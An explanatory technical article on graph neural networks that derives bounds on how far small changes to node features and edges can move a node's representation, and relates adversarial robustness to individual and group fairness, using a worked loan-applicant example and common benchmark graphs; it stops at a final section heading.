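# Individual fairness and adversarial robustness of graph neural networks under small changes to features and edges

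## What does a graph neural network compute, and what counts as a small change to its input?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data whose items are connected, such as papers that cite one another or customers who have signed for the same loan. For each item, the model computes a vector of numbers, called the item's representation, by repeatedly combining the item's own data with its neighbours' data. It then uses that vector to make a prediction. Companies use GNNs to recommend products and detect fraud, and researchers have tried them on decisions about loans and bail.

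Because a GNN's prediction for one person depends on that person's neighbours in the graph, a small change to one person's data, or to one connection, can alter the outcome for someone else. Two lines of research deal with this. Researchers on adversarial robustness study whether a small, deliberate change to the input can alter a prediction. Researchers on individual fairness require that similar people receive similar outcomes, so that a model does not approve a loan for one of two nearly identical applicants and refuse the other. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021) combined the two in a training method for GNNs called NIFTY, and built three datasets that much of the later work uses.

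### From a graph to a prediction

A graph consists of nodes and edges. In a hypothetical example, the nodes are four loan applicants, Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, and an edge means that two people have co-signed a loan. The only edges connect Ana to Ben, Ben to Carla, and Carla to Dev. The model takes two matrices as input. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per applicant, with entries such as income and outstanding debt. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 in position $(i,j)$ if applicants $i$ and $j$ share an edge and a 0 otherwise. In node classification, the bank knows the labels of some nodes (repaid or defaulted), and the model predicts the rest.

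GNNs do this by message passing. In each layer every node collects the current vectors of its neighbours, merges them into one, and uses the result to update its own vector. The merging step has to work for any number of neighbours since, as Xia, Peng and colleagues note in *Graph Learning* (2025), graphs lack the regular layout of an image. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced what has become the standard version, the graph convolutional network (GCN). One layer of it is

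$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\hat{A}\, H^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\right), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$$

where

- $H^{(l)}$ is the matrix of representations after $l$ layers, one row per node, with $H^{(0)} = X$;
- $\tilde{A} = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix plus the identity matrix $I$, so that each node counts as its own neighbour;
- $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix whose entry $\tilde{D}_{ii} = \sum_j \tilde{A}_{ij}$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$, itself included;
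- $W^{(l)}$ is the weight matrix of the layer, which training adjusts and which all nodes share;
- $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity, usually the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero.

The matrix $\hat{A}$ averages over neighbours, giving node $j$ weight $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ in the sum for its neighbour $i$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the two neighbour counts. The weights need not add up to one, so "average" is slightly loose. Suppose each applicant's only feature is a rescaled credit score, which is 1.0 for Ana, 0.8 for Ben, 0.2 for Carla and −1.0 for Dev. Ana's count is 2 and Ben's is 3, so Ana's new value, before the weight matrix and the nonlinearity are applied, is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1.0) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{6}}(0.8) \approx 0.83$.

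Kipf and Welling's full model stacks two such layers and ends in a softmax, a function that turns scores into class probabilities:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat{A} X W^{(0)})\, W^{(1)}\right)$$

Each layer lets features from one edge further away affect a node's prediction. With two layers, Ana's prediction depends on Ben's and Carla's features but not on Dev's.

### Perturbations, budgets and the timing of an attack

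A feature perturbation replaces $X$ by some $X'$, for example when Ben overstates his income. A structural perturbation replaces $A$ by $A'$, for example when Ana and Dev co-sign a loan. Either change counts as small if it stays within a budget. For numerical features, the budget is usually a bound on a norm, $\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon$. With $p = 2$ this limits the straight-line length of the change, and with $p = \infty$ it limits the largest change to any single feature. For edges, the budget is a maximum number of flips, where a flip adds a missing edge or deletes an existing one.

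Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, the first study of such attacks on graphs with node features, put both kinds into one budget $\Delta$:

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i} |X_{ui} - X'_{ui}| + \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta$$

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) still uses this form. It suits the data that Zügner and colleagues had in mind, where a feature records whether a word occurs in a paper and every change counts as exactly one unit. It suits data on loan applicants less well. If income is recorded in thousands of euros, a raise of 1,000 euros counts as much as a new edge, but only because of the choice of units.

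Zügner and colleagues also let the attacker control only certain nodes. If the target is not one of them, the attacker can influence it only by changing the data of the nodes it does control. They argued that limiting the number of changes is not enough to keep an attack unnoticed, and allowed only perturbations that preserve properties such as the distribution of neighbour counts.

An evasion attack changes the data to which the bank applies its trained model, while a poisoning attack changes the data before the bank trains on it. Evasion is the more natural threat for most machine learning, but GNNs often train on a graph that already contains the nodes they will be tested on. Kipf and Welling's training procedure, for example, uses only 20 labels per class but takes in the features and edges of every node, including those whose labels it has to predict. Anyone who tampers with a test node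 before training has therefore tampered with the training data too, so Zügner and colleagues considered evasion unrealistic in this setting and concentrated on poisoning. Poisoning is harder for the attacker, who must anticipate how retraining will change the model.

### Why an edge is harder to handle than a pixel

Much of the work on adversarial robustness began with images, where an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small to see. An edge is either present or absent, so an attacker cannot change it by an infinitesimal amount, and methods that follow the gradient in tiny steps do not carry over directly. Checking every possible combination of edge changes is also infeasible. Cora, a small graph by current standards, has 2,708 nodes and hence about 3.7 million pairs between which an attacker could add or remove an edge, and there are more than $10^{30}$ ways to choose five of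 them. A person could not spot such changes by looking at a graph of that size.

An edge also has a wider effect than a pixel, which affects only the prediction for its own image. Suppose Ana and Dev co-sign a loan in the example. Everyone now has three neighbours, counting themselves, and Ana's first-layer value becomes $(1.0 + 0.8 - 1.0)/3 \approx 0.27$ instead of 0.83. Ben's value changes too, although his features and edges are the same, because Ana's higher neighbour count lowers her weight in his sum. In general, flipping one edge in a GCN with $k$ layers can alter the representation of every node within $k$ steps of either end. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes a single well-chosen edge as able to shift a prediction far from the change. In a GCN, that distance cannot exceed the number of layers, though in a dense graph two steps may reach a large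 share of the nodes.

According to *PEANUT* (2026), a paper on graph attacks, a feature perturbation changes the values passed along the same paths, whereas a structural perturbation changes the paths. In the layer formula, $X$ enters only at the first layer, while $\hat{A}$ enters at every layer.

### Lipschitz constant and margin

Whether a perturbation changes a prediction depends on how far the output moves and on how far it has to move. The Lipschitz constant bounds the first. For a function $f$ it is the smallest $K$ such that

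$$\|f(x') - f(x)\| \le K\,\|x' - x\| \quad \text{for all inputs } x, x'$$

Agarwal and colleagues apply this to a node $u$ by letting $x$ stand for the node's features together with its row of the adjacency matrix. This version doesn't cover changes elsewhere in the neighbourhood. If Carla's income changes, Ana's representation changes too, but Ana's own features and edges do not, so the right-hand side is zero and no finite $K$ satisfies the bound. To cover changes anywhere in the neighbourhood, the right-hand side must include all of $X$ and $A$.

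The margin measures how far the output has to move. Ngo and colleagues define it for a node $v$ with true class $y$ as

$$M_v = g(v)_y - \max_{c \ne y} g(v)_c$$

where $g(v)_c$ is the model's score for class $c$. If the model gives Ana 0.62 for "will repay" and 0.38 for "will default", and she does repay, her margin is 0.24. A negative margin means that the model is already wrong. Other work puts the predicted class in place of the true one, which makes the margin computable for people whose outcome nobody knows yet.

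If each class score has Lipschitz constant $K$, a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ changes any score by at most $K\varepsilon$ and the gap between two scores by at most $2K\varepsilon$. A correct prediction therefore stays correct under every perturbation of that size if its margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest scores, is above $2K\varepsilon$.

### Three definitions of fairness

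Individual fairness goes back to Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, who wrote it as a Lipschitz condition. A classifier $M$ assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes, and it is fair if for every two people $x$ and $y$

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y)$$

Here $d$ measures how different the two people are for the task at hand, and $D$ is a distance between distributions. Suppose $d$ is 0.05 for Ana and Ben, and $D$ is the statistical distance, one of the two choices Dwork and colleagues discuss. With only two outcomes, Ana's and Ben's chances of approval may differ by at most five percentage points. A bank that gives everyone the same chance satisfies the condition trivially, so the condition is useful only alongside a requirement for accuracy. Work on graphs often replaces $d$ with a similarity matrix, a table with one entry for each pair of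 nodes.

Group fairness compares statistics across demographic groups. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Graph Mining*, give its most common form, demographic parity, for a prediction $\hat{Y}$ (1 means approval) and a sensitive attribute $S$ such as gender:

$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid S = 0) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid S = 1)$$

Papers usually report the absolute difference between the two sides. A related measure, equal opportunity, makes the same comparison only among people whose true label is favourable. Dwork and colleagues objected that parity can hold while individuals fare badly. A bank could meet it by approving the members of a minority who are least likely to repay, perhaps to make the minority look like a bad credit risk.

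Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare a person with the same person in a world where the sensitive attribute had been different. With $X$ for the person's other features and $U$ for unobserved background factors, they require

$$P(\hat{Y}_{S \leftarrow s}(U) = y \mid X = x, S = s) = P(\hat{Y}_{S \leftarrow s'}(U) = y \mid X = x, S = s)$$

for every outcome $y$ and every alternative value $s'$. The subscript $S \leftarrow s'$ means that a causal model sets the attribute to $s'$ and recomputes everything the attribute influences. If Ana earns less because employers underpay women, her income changes along with her gender. Agarwal and colleagues use a much simpler test for GNNs, in which they flip the attribute, hold all else constant, and require the same representation. That needs no causal model, but it misses any discrimination that works through income.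 Dong and colleagues also describe a stricter version for graphs, which lets the attributes of neighbours change and the edges respond.

### The graphs that researchers test on

Most robustness experiments use citation graphs, in which nodes are papers, edges are citations, features record the words in each paper and the label is its topic. Some also use co-author graphs, in which nodes are researchers and edges are joint papers. Fairness experiments more often use the three graphs that Agarwal and colleagues made from tables of bank clients, defendants released on bail and credit-card holders. The sizes below come from Kipf and Welling for the citation graphs and from Agarwal and colleagues for the others.

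| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Features | Prediction | Sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | topic (7 classes) | none |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 3,703 | topic (6 classes) | none |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | topic (3 classes) | none |
| German credit | 1,000 | 22,242 | 27 | good or bad credit risk | gender |
| Recidivism (bail) | 18,876 | 321,308 | 18 | bail or no bail | race |
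| Credit defaulter | 30,000 | 1,436,858 | 13 | default or no default | age |

The papers in the citation graphs have no gender or race, so these graphs fit fairness research poorly. In its link-prediction experiments, *FairProp* (2026) therefore treats odd- and even-numbered topics as two demographic groups.

The same budget also allows a different proportional change in the two families. A node has four neighbours on average in Cora and about 96 in the credit defaulter graph, so flipping one edge changes a quarter of a typical neighbourhood in Cora and about one per cent in the credit defaulter graph.

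A more serious difficulty is that the edges in the German credit graph do not represent known dealings between clients. Agarwal and colleagues computed a similarity score for each pair of clients from their features and drew an edge wherever the score reached 80 per cent of the maximum. They set the threshold at 60 per cent for the bail graph and 70 per cent for the credit defaulter graph. Other rules are just as defensible. *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (2026) joins each of the same thousand clients to the ten most similar ones and gets 11,392 edges, about half as many as Agarwal and colleagues.

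Edges in the credit graphs follow from the features, so nobody can add one directly, as an author can in a citation graph by citing a paper. An attacker who inserts an edge without changing the features creates a graph that the construction rule could never produce. Changing only the features causes a similar problem. A client who pays off a debt becomes similar to different people and ought to get new edges, but Agarwal and colleagues perturb features and edges independently. Structural perturbations of these graphs make more sense as a model of arbitrary choices in the construction, such as a threshold of 80 rather than 78 per cent, than as a model of fraud.

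It is also doubtful whether a GNN is useful on this data. In *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024) compared a GCN with a multilayer perceptron, an ordinary neural network that uses each person's features but no edges. The perceptron was more accurate on the bail graph (88.1 against 84.5 per cent) and the credit defaulter graph (76.9 against 73.6). On German credit the two were equally accurate, but the perceptron had a far smaller gap in demographic parity (7 points against 37). The researchers explain that edges built from features repeat what the features already contain. This matters for robustness because a model that ignores edges is immune to every structural perturbation, and on these graphs it loses no accuracy by ignoring them.

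Qian and colleagues offer replacements. Three are the old graphs with edges removed, and in two of the three also added, according to the labels and sensitive attributes of the people they join. In the German credit graph, for example, they deleted 4,000 edges between people with different labels and added 2,500 between people with the same label. A GCN is more accurate on all three altered graphs, but the choice of edges now depends on the labels it has to predict. Two other graphs come from Twitter and have real edges, which record who follows whom. In one of these, a graph of 3,508 athletes, the GCN identifies a player's sport with 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 67 per cent for the perceptron. An attacker could add an edge there by clicking "follow", though mistaking a baseball player for a basketball player would do little harm. *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks*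 (2025) repeats the complaint about graphs made from tables, but the experiments in *FairProp*, from October 2026, still include the credit and bail graphs.

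## How far can one changed feature or edge move a node's representation?

Whether Ana's prediction can flip depends partly on how far her representation can move. For a GCN, we can derive a limit on that movement from the layer formula with a few lines of algebra. Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, derived one limit for changed features and another for changed edges. Both contain the product of the sizes of the weight matrices, and the limit for edges also grows with the number of layers.

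### A changed feature

The derivation uses two norms. The Frobenius norm $\|X\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and it measures the size of tables of features and representations. The spectral norm $\|W\|_2$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, and it measures the size of the matrices that a layer multiplies by. Multiplying a table by a matrix, from either side, scales the table's Frobenius norm by at most the matrix's spectral norm.

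Suppose $X$ changes to $X'$ while the graph stays the same. Before the nonlinearity, the two versions of a layer's output differ by $\hat{A}(H'^{(l)} - H^{(l)})W^{(l)}$. ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so

$$\|H'^{(l+1)} - H^{(l+1)}\|_F \le \|\hat{A}\|_2\,\|W^{(l)}\|_2\,\|H'^{(l)} - H^{(l)}\|_F$$

The factor $\|\hat{A}\|_2$ equals exactly 1, as Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2020) note in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks under Edge Rewiring*. To see why, take any vector $z$ with one entry per node. Then

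$$\sum_i z_i^2 \pm z^\top \hat{A} z = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \tilde{A}_{ij}\left(\frac{z_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} \pm \frac{z_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right)^2 \ge 0$$

so every eigenvalue of $\hat{A}$ lies between −1 and 1, and the vector with entries $\sqrt{d_i}$ has eigenvalue 1. For a symmetric matrix, the largest absolute eigenvalue is the spectral norm. Repeating the step for all $L$ layers gives

$$\|H'^{(L)} - H^{(L)}\|_F \le P\,\|X' - X\|_F, \qquad P = \prod_{l=0}^{L-1}\|W^{(l)}\|_2$$

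Without the normalisation, the graph itself could also amplify a change. The largest eigenvalue of a plain adjacency matrix is at least the average number of neighbours, which is about 96 in the credit defaulter graph. Two layers that summed over neighbours could therefore amplify a change more than 9,000-fold, not counting the effect of the weight matrices.

*Taming Gradient Oversmoothing and Expansion in Graph Neural Networks* (Park and Kim, 2024) uses the same one-layer bound to keep very deep networks trainable, and extends it to networks in which each node's weights add up to one, as in a plain mean. But that condition does not guarantee the bound's factor of 1 when movement is measured as Euclidean length across all nodes. Suppose 100 applicants have each co-signed a loan with Eva and with nobody else. If Eva's feature changes by 1, each of the 100 means moves by ½, and the Euclidean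 length of the whole movement is 5. In a GCN it is about 0.7, because Eva's high neighbour count lowers her weight. For means, the factor of 1 holds only if one measures the largest movement of any single node.

These bounds cover all nodes at once. To follow one node, Abbahaddou and colleagues add up the walks that lead to it. Each layer carries a change across one edge and multiplies it by that edge's weight in $\hat{A}$, which for node $u$ gives

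$$\|h'_u - h_u\|_2 \le P \sum_v (\hat{A}^L)_{uv}\,\|x'_v - x_v\|_2$$

The entry $(\hat{A}^L)_{uv}$ is the total weight of all $L$-step walks from $u$ to $v$, where a step may stay at the same node. With two layers, Ana's entries are 0.42 for herself, 0.34 for Ben, 0.14 for Carla and 0 for Dev.

If all nodes have the same number of neighbours, the weights of the walks from any node add up to exactly 1, however dense the graph is, because a node with more neighbours gives each of them a smaller weight. Uneven neighbour counts matter more than density. Eva's weights in a single layer add up to about 7, so she could move by about 7 if all her neighbours changed by 1. Abbahaddou and colleagues conclude instead that feature attacks do more harm in dense graphs, because these contain more walks. They present their results as limits on the probability of a large movement, but the inequality behind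 them holds for every perturbation within the budget, so it is a worst-case bound.

### A changed edge

Now the features stay fixed and $\hat{A}$ changes to $\hat{A}' = \hat{A} + E$. Leaving out the layer index, the difference before the nonlinearity splits into two parts:

$$\hat{A}'H'W - \hat{A}HW = \hat{A}'(H' - H)W + EHW$$

The part with $H' - H$ carries forward the error from earlier layers. The part with $E$ is fresh error, and every layer adds some because every layer uses the altered matrix. Write $e_l$ for the error $\|H'^{(l)} - H^{(l)}\|_F$ and $w_l$ for $\|W^{(l)}\|_2$. Since $\hat{A}'$ also has norm 1,

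$$e_{l+1} \le w_l\left(e_l + \|E\|_2\,\|H^{(l)}\|_F\right), \qquad \|H^{(l)}\|_F \le w_0 \cdots w_{l-1}\,\|X\|_F$$

The inequality on the right is the feature bound again, with all-zero features as the comparison. The error starts at $e_0 = 0$. After one layer it is at most $w_0\|E\|_2\|X\|_F$. The second layer passes that on, multiplied by $w_1$, and adds an equal amount, which makes $2w_0w_1\|E\|_2\|X\|_F$. After $L$ layers,

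$$\|H'^{(L)} - H^{(L)}\|_F \le L\,\|E\|_2\,P\,\|X\|_F$$

If the features change too, the right side gains the term $P\,\|X' - X\|_F$. Velasco, Rychtenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Graph neural networks and non-commuting operators*, prove a similar bound that combines both changes for a wider family of networks, including ones that use several graphs on the same nodes. Kenlay and colleagues give the edge bound for GCNs without nonlinearities. Abbahaddou and colleagues print a looser version, in which the product of the norms is squared, although their recursion leads to the bound above.

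Kenlay and colleagues show that the norm of $E$ lies between its largest entry and its largest row sum, both in absolute value. When Ana and Dev co-sign a loan, the largest entry is 0.33, the largest row sum is 0.57, and the norm is 0.51. A new edge between $u$ and $v$ creates an entry of $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, where $d_u$ and $d_v$ include the new neighbours. Joining two nodes with few neighbours therefore must change the matrix noticeably, while joining two hubs may barely change it. Kenlay and colleagues also consider swapping the endpoints of two edges so that every node keeps the same number of neighbours. By their formula, this changes the matrix by at most 0.2 if the four nodes have nine neighbours each, and by at most 0.02 if they have 99.

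*ASEHybrid* (2026) has a similar result for $K$ edited edges. The matrix changes by at most a constant times $K$ divided by the smallest neighbour count, provided that the counts do not differ too much. Its bound on representations leaves out the factor $L$, so it cannot hold at every depth. For example, if two large, separate groups of nodes are each fully connected, adding a single edge between them barely alters $\hat{A}$, yet after enough layers of averaging both groups end up close to a common value.

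### Why nodes with few neighbours move further

A simpler layer, which replaces each node's value with the mean of its own value and its neighbours' values, shows the effect of neighbour counts. Suppose all features are 0 and an attacker adds one neighbour with feature 1. A node that had one neighbour now averages three values and moves by 1/3. A node that had nine now averages eleven and moves by only 1/11, because more unchanged values dilute the new one.

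In a GCN the new neighbour's own connections matter as well. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) points out that an attacker does more by linking the target to a node with few neighbours, since the weight $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$ is then larger. With the features as before, one layer moves the target this far:

| Target's neighbours before the attack | Mean | GCN, new neighbour has no other edges | GCN, new neighbour has 48 other edges |
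|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

How far a new edge moves a node's representation can depend more on how many neighbours the new neighbour has than on how many the node itself has. For example, a node with nine neighbours moves further when it gains a neighbour with no other edges than a node with one neighbour does when it gains a hub.

Having more neighbours reduces the movement but doesn't cap it. If the new neighbour's feature were 11 instead of 1, the mean of the node with nine neighbours would move by 1. *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021) explains the weakness of GCNs to single edges using the breakdown point, which is the share of values one must corrupt to move a summary arbitrarily far. Corrupting one value is enough for a mean, but a median requires corrupting about half of them, and in the example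 above it would stay at 0 for both nodes. The example also suggests why added edges tend to do more damage than deleted ones. Where neighbours resemble each other, removing one hardly changes the mean, while an attacker can add one that differs as much as possible.

A large movement does not always flip the prediction. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) found that nodes with more neighbours need more edge changes before a GCN misclassifies them. But in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023), the median node with a single neighbour, in a version of Cora, kept its prediction through more than ten edge changes. Ten new neighbours with feature 1 would move such a node by 10/12 in the averaging example, so a prediction that stays the same must have a wide margin or depend little on the node's neighbours.

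### From a margin to a safe radius

Let $K$ be a Lipschitz constant for the whole vector of class scores, measured by Euclidean length. A perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ moves the vector by at most $K\varepsilon$. The gap between two scores changes most when one rises and the other falls by the same amount, $K\varepsilon/\sqrt{2}$ each, which changes the gap by $\sqrt{2}K\varepsilon$. With a margin of $M$, the prediction therefore cannot change within the radius

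$$r = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,K}$$

This slightly improves on the earlier $2K\varepsilon$ rule, where $K$ limited each score separately. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states a general version for other norms.

Suppose a two-layer GCN has $P = 3$ and Ana's margin is 0.24, as before. The final softmax has a Lipschitz constant of ½, so $K = 1.5$ and $r \approx 0.11$. A change to the four credit scores can't flip her prediction if the change's Euclidean length is below 0.11. If only Ben's score changes, the walk weight of 0.34 reduces $K$ to 0.51 and increases the radius to 0.33. If only Dev's score changes, Ana's prediction stays the same whatever score he reports.

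For the edge between Ana and Dev, the same calculation gives no guarantee. The structural bound allows the scores to move by up to $2 \times 0.51 \times 3 \times 1.64 \approx 5.0$, where 1.64 is the norm of the four credit scores. It therefore allows the gap between the two probabilities to change by up to 3.5, but that gap cannot change by more than 2.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound, warns against judging robustness by the margin alone. An ordinary network may have a much larger margin, yet a much smaller input change can erase it. For example, multiplying the last weight matrix by ten makes every gap between raw scores ten times as wide, but it also multiplies $K$ by ten, so the radius does not change. A small $K$ is not enough either, because a network trained without regard to margins can have radii close to zero. Methods that train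 for both a large margin and a small $K$ are covered later.

### Why the actual movement is smaller

Adding the edge between Ana and Dev shows how quickly the gap between the bound and the actual change grows. With every weight set to 1 and no nonlinearity, the four values move a total Euclidean distance of 0.75 after one layer, and the bound is 0.84. After two layers, the movement shrinks to 0.61 because averaging smooths it out, while the bound doubles to 1.67.

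The weight matrices also loosen the bound, because the product of their norms equals the true stretch only if the direction one layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies two features by 2 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 2. The product of the norms is 4, but together the layers multiply both features by 0.2.

For edges, the factor $\|X\|_F$ weakens the bound further because it grows with the graph. If each of Cora's 2,708 papers has a feature vector of length 1, the factor is about 52. Abbahaddou and colleagues infer that larger graphs are less robust because they contain more targets. That makes sense for the total error over all nodes, but the bound for a single prediction need only include the features of nodes within $L$ steps, so distant additions to the graph do not weaken it.

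Bounds of this type are sometimes fairly close. In experiments on synthetic data and a film recommendation task, Velasco and colleagues found that their bound was within a small factor of the measured error. However, they had trained those networks under constraints that kept the bound small, and it may not be as close for an ordinary network.

The Jacobian gives a more realistic estimate, because it describes the model at the actual input instead of the worst one. For a GCN without nonlinearities, the derivative of node $u$'s representation with respect to node $v$'s features is

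$$\frac{\partial h_u}{\partial x_v} = (\hat{A}^L)_{uv}\,\left(W^{(0)} W^{(1)} \cdots W^{(L-1)}\right)^\top$$

This formula multiplies the weight matrices before taking the norm, which removes the slack from mismatched directions. With ReLU, it also drops every path through a hidden unit that outputs zero for the current input. The network's Lipschitz constant is the Jacobian's largest norm over all inputs, and $P$ is an upper bound on that constant.

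The Jacobian, however, guarantees nothing beyond very small changes. For example, a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ has zero derivative at $x = 0.9$, but raising $x$ to 1.5 raises the output to 0.5. Edges are either present or absent, so adding or removing one is never a very small change. If the new neighbour in the averaging example had an edge of weight $t$, the node with one neighbour would move by $t/(2+t)$. The derivative at $t = 0$ is ½, but a full edge moves the node by only ⅓. For the node with nine neighbours, the derivative is 1/10 and a full edge moves it by 1/11. Gradients therefore exaggerate the effect of a new edge most where a node has few neighbours, at least in this kind of layer.

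Some layers have no finite Lipschitz constant with respect to edges. *Reinforcement Learning for Global-Local Control of Dynamic Networks* (2026) bounds the combined effect of changing features and edge weights. For layers that take a mean, the bound holds only while the set of edges stays the same, because adding an edge can shift the mean abruptly, even if the edge's weight is tiny.

### The spectral view

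Signal processing offers another route to the same bounds, and explains where the factor $L$ comes from. Arghal, Lei and Saeedi Bidokhti (2021), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Probabilistic Lipschitz Constraints*, treat each layer as a graph filter, meaning a polynomial in a symmetric matrix $S$ that describes the graph:

$$h *_S x = \sum_{k=1}^{K} h_k S^{k-1} x, \qquad H(\lambda) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} h_k \lambda^{k-1}$$

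In these formulas, $K$ is the number of coefficients $h_k$. Each eigenvector of $S$ is a pattern of values across the nodes, and the filter multiplies the eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by the frequency response $H(\lambda)$. Any change in the features is a sum of multiples of these eigenvectors. Because the eigenvectors are orthogonal, the filter stretches the change by at most the largest $|H(\lambda)|$ over the graph's eigenvalues, and by exactly that much when the change is a multiple of the corresponding eigenvector. This maximum is therefore the Lipschitz constant for feature changes.

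This holds only for Euclidean length, although Arghal and colleagues state it for every $p$-norm. For example, a GCN layer has the response $H(\lambda) = \lambda$, with a maximum of 1, but if all four credit scores rise by 0.1, Ben's value rises by 0.107, so the largest change to any one node is greater after the layer than before it.

For the four applicants, the eigenvalues of $\hat{A}$ are 1, 0.73, 0.17 and −0.23. Two layers without nonlinearities multiply each eigenvector by its $\lambda^2$, which is 1, 0.53, 0.03 and 0.05 respectively. Only the first eigenvector, in which all four applicants move in the same direction, keeps its full size. A change to one person's score consists mostly of the other three, so it shrinks. If Ben's score rises by 1, the total movement is 0.62 after one layer and 0.58 after two, below the bound of 1.

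Changing an edge alters the eigenvalues, and a slight shift in an eigenvalue changes the output a great deal if the response $H$ is steep near it. Kenlay and colleagues show that for a filter $\sum_k \theta_k \lambda^k$ the output changes by at most $\sum_k k|\theta_k|$ times $\|E\|_2$, relative to the size of the input. That sum also bounds the slope of the response between −1 and 1. For $L$ GCN layers the response is $\lambda^L$, which never exceeds 1 in size but has slope $L$ at $\lambda = 1$. The edge bound therefore has a factor of $L$, while the feature bound doesn't grow with depth because it depends on the size of the response rather than its slope.

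*Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) uses this approach to estimate the effect of a few changed edges from the eigenvectors of the original graph alone, without decomposing every altered graph. *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks* (2019) ties the size of the allowed change in a weighted graph to the local edge weights. If the limit were instead a fixed fraction of the whole graph's norm, heavy edges in one region would allow drastic changes in another region where all edges are light.

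### Comparing the trees that a GNN sees

The bounds so far compare a graph with an altered copy of itself, so each node has a known counterpart in the copy. *Tree Mover's Distance* (Chuang and Jegelka, 2022) compares any two graphs, using the computation trees that describe the information a GNN can use at each node. The node is the root of its tree, its neighbours form the next level, their neighbours form the level after that, and so on. Nodes can repeat. In Ana's tree, her neighbour Ben appears below her, and Ana appears again below Ben.

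The distance between two trees is the distance between the features of their roots plus the cheapest way of matching their subtrees:

$$\mathrm{TD}(T_a, T_b) = \|x_a - x_b\| + w \cdot \mathrm{OT}(\mathcal{T}_a, \mathcal{T}_b)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}_a$ and $\mathcal{T}_b$ are the collections of subtrees below the two roots, and $w$ is a weight that may vary with depth. OT (optimal transport) is the smallest total distance over all ways of pairing the subtrees in one collection with those in the other, where the distance between two subtrees is again a tree distance. If one root has fewer subtrees, blank trees with all-zero features make up the difference. The Tree Mover's Distance between two graphs applies the same matching to the trees of all their nodes.

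With two-level trees and $w = 1$, Ana's tree moves by 1.0 when she gains Dev as a neighbour, because her root and Ben's 0.8 are unchanged and Dev's −1.0 is matched with a blank. A layer that sums a node's own value and its neighbours' values gives her 1.8 before and 0.8 after, also a change of 1.0. The change would still be 1.0 if she had started with nine neighbours instead of one. Having many neighbours reduces the effect of a new one through averaging, so GNNs that sum lack this protection.

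Chuang and Jegelka prove their main theorem for such a network, the graph isomorphism network, when it makes one prediction for a whole graph. The outputs for two graphs differ by at most the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants times the Tree Mover's Distance, computed with weights $w$ taken from Pascal's triangle. The weights are needed because each sum includes a node's own vector as well as its neighbours', so a feature two steps away can reach the node by several routes, crossing an edge in some layers and staying at the same node in others. Changing one node's feature changes the distance by at most the size of the change times a weighted count of the walks that start at that node, which also limits the effect on the output. The bound for dropping an edge is larger when its endpoints have many walks and large features around them.

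Chuang and Jegelka trained networks of different depths on MUTAG, a set of small molecules. For random pairs of molecules, the difference in output correlated strongly with the Tree Mover's Distance and hardly at all with an earlier graph distance. They also plotted a Lipschitz bound that was reasonably close to the measured changes. But they estimated its constant from the largest ratio in a sample of pairs, so the plot is little evidence of how loose the product of layer constants is. The distance is slow to compute for large graphs, taking about a third of a second for a pair of molecules with 30 nodes and 32 seconds for a pair of graphs with 284.

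Two different graphs can have a distance of zero. According to the *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (2025), the distance separates the same graphs as the Weisfeiler-Leman test, which repeatedly relabels each node based on its neighbours' labels. Ordinary message-passing GNNs cannot separate graphs that this test does not separate, so they give identical outputs for graphs at distance zero.

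Later work extends the result to single nodes. *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* (2025) uses a related measure called the unrolling distance. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) proves that GNNs with means or normalised sums are Lipschitz in suitable tree distances between any two nodes, in the same graph or different ones. The inequality can therefore be applied to two different people as well as to one person before and after a change. In the original graph, Ana's root differs from Ben's by 0.2. The matching of their neighbours with the smallest total difference pairs Ben's 0.8 with Ana's 1.0 and a blank with Carla's 0.2, which adds 0.4. The two applicants are 0.6 apart, and the summing layer gives them 1.8 and 2.0.

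## Is individual fairness the same requirement as adversarial robustness?

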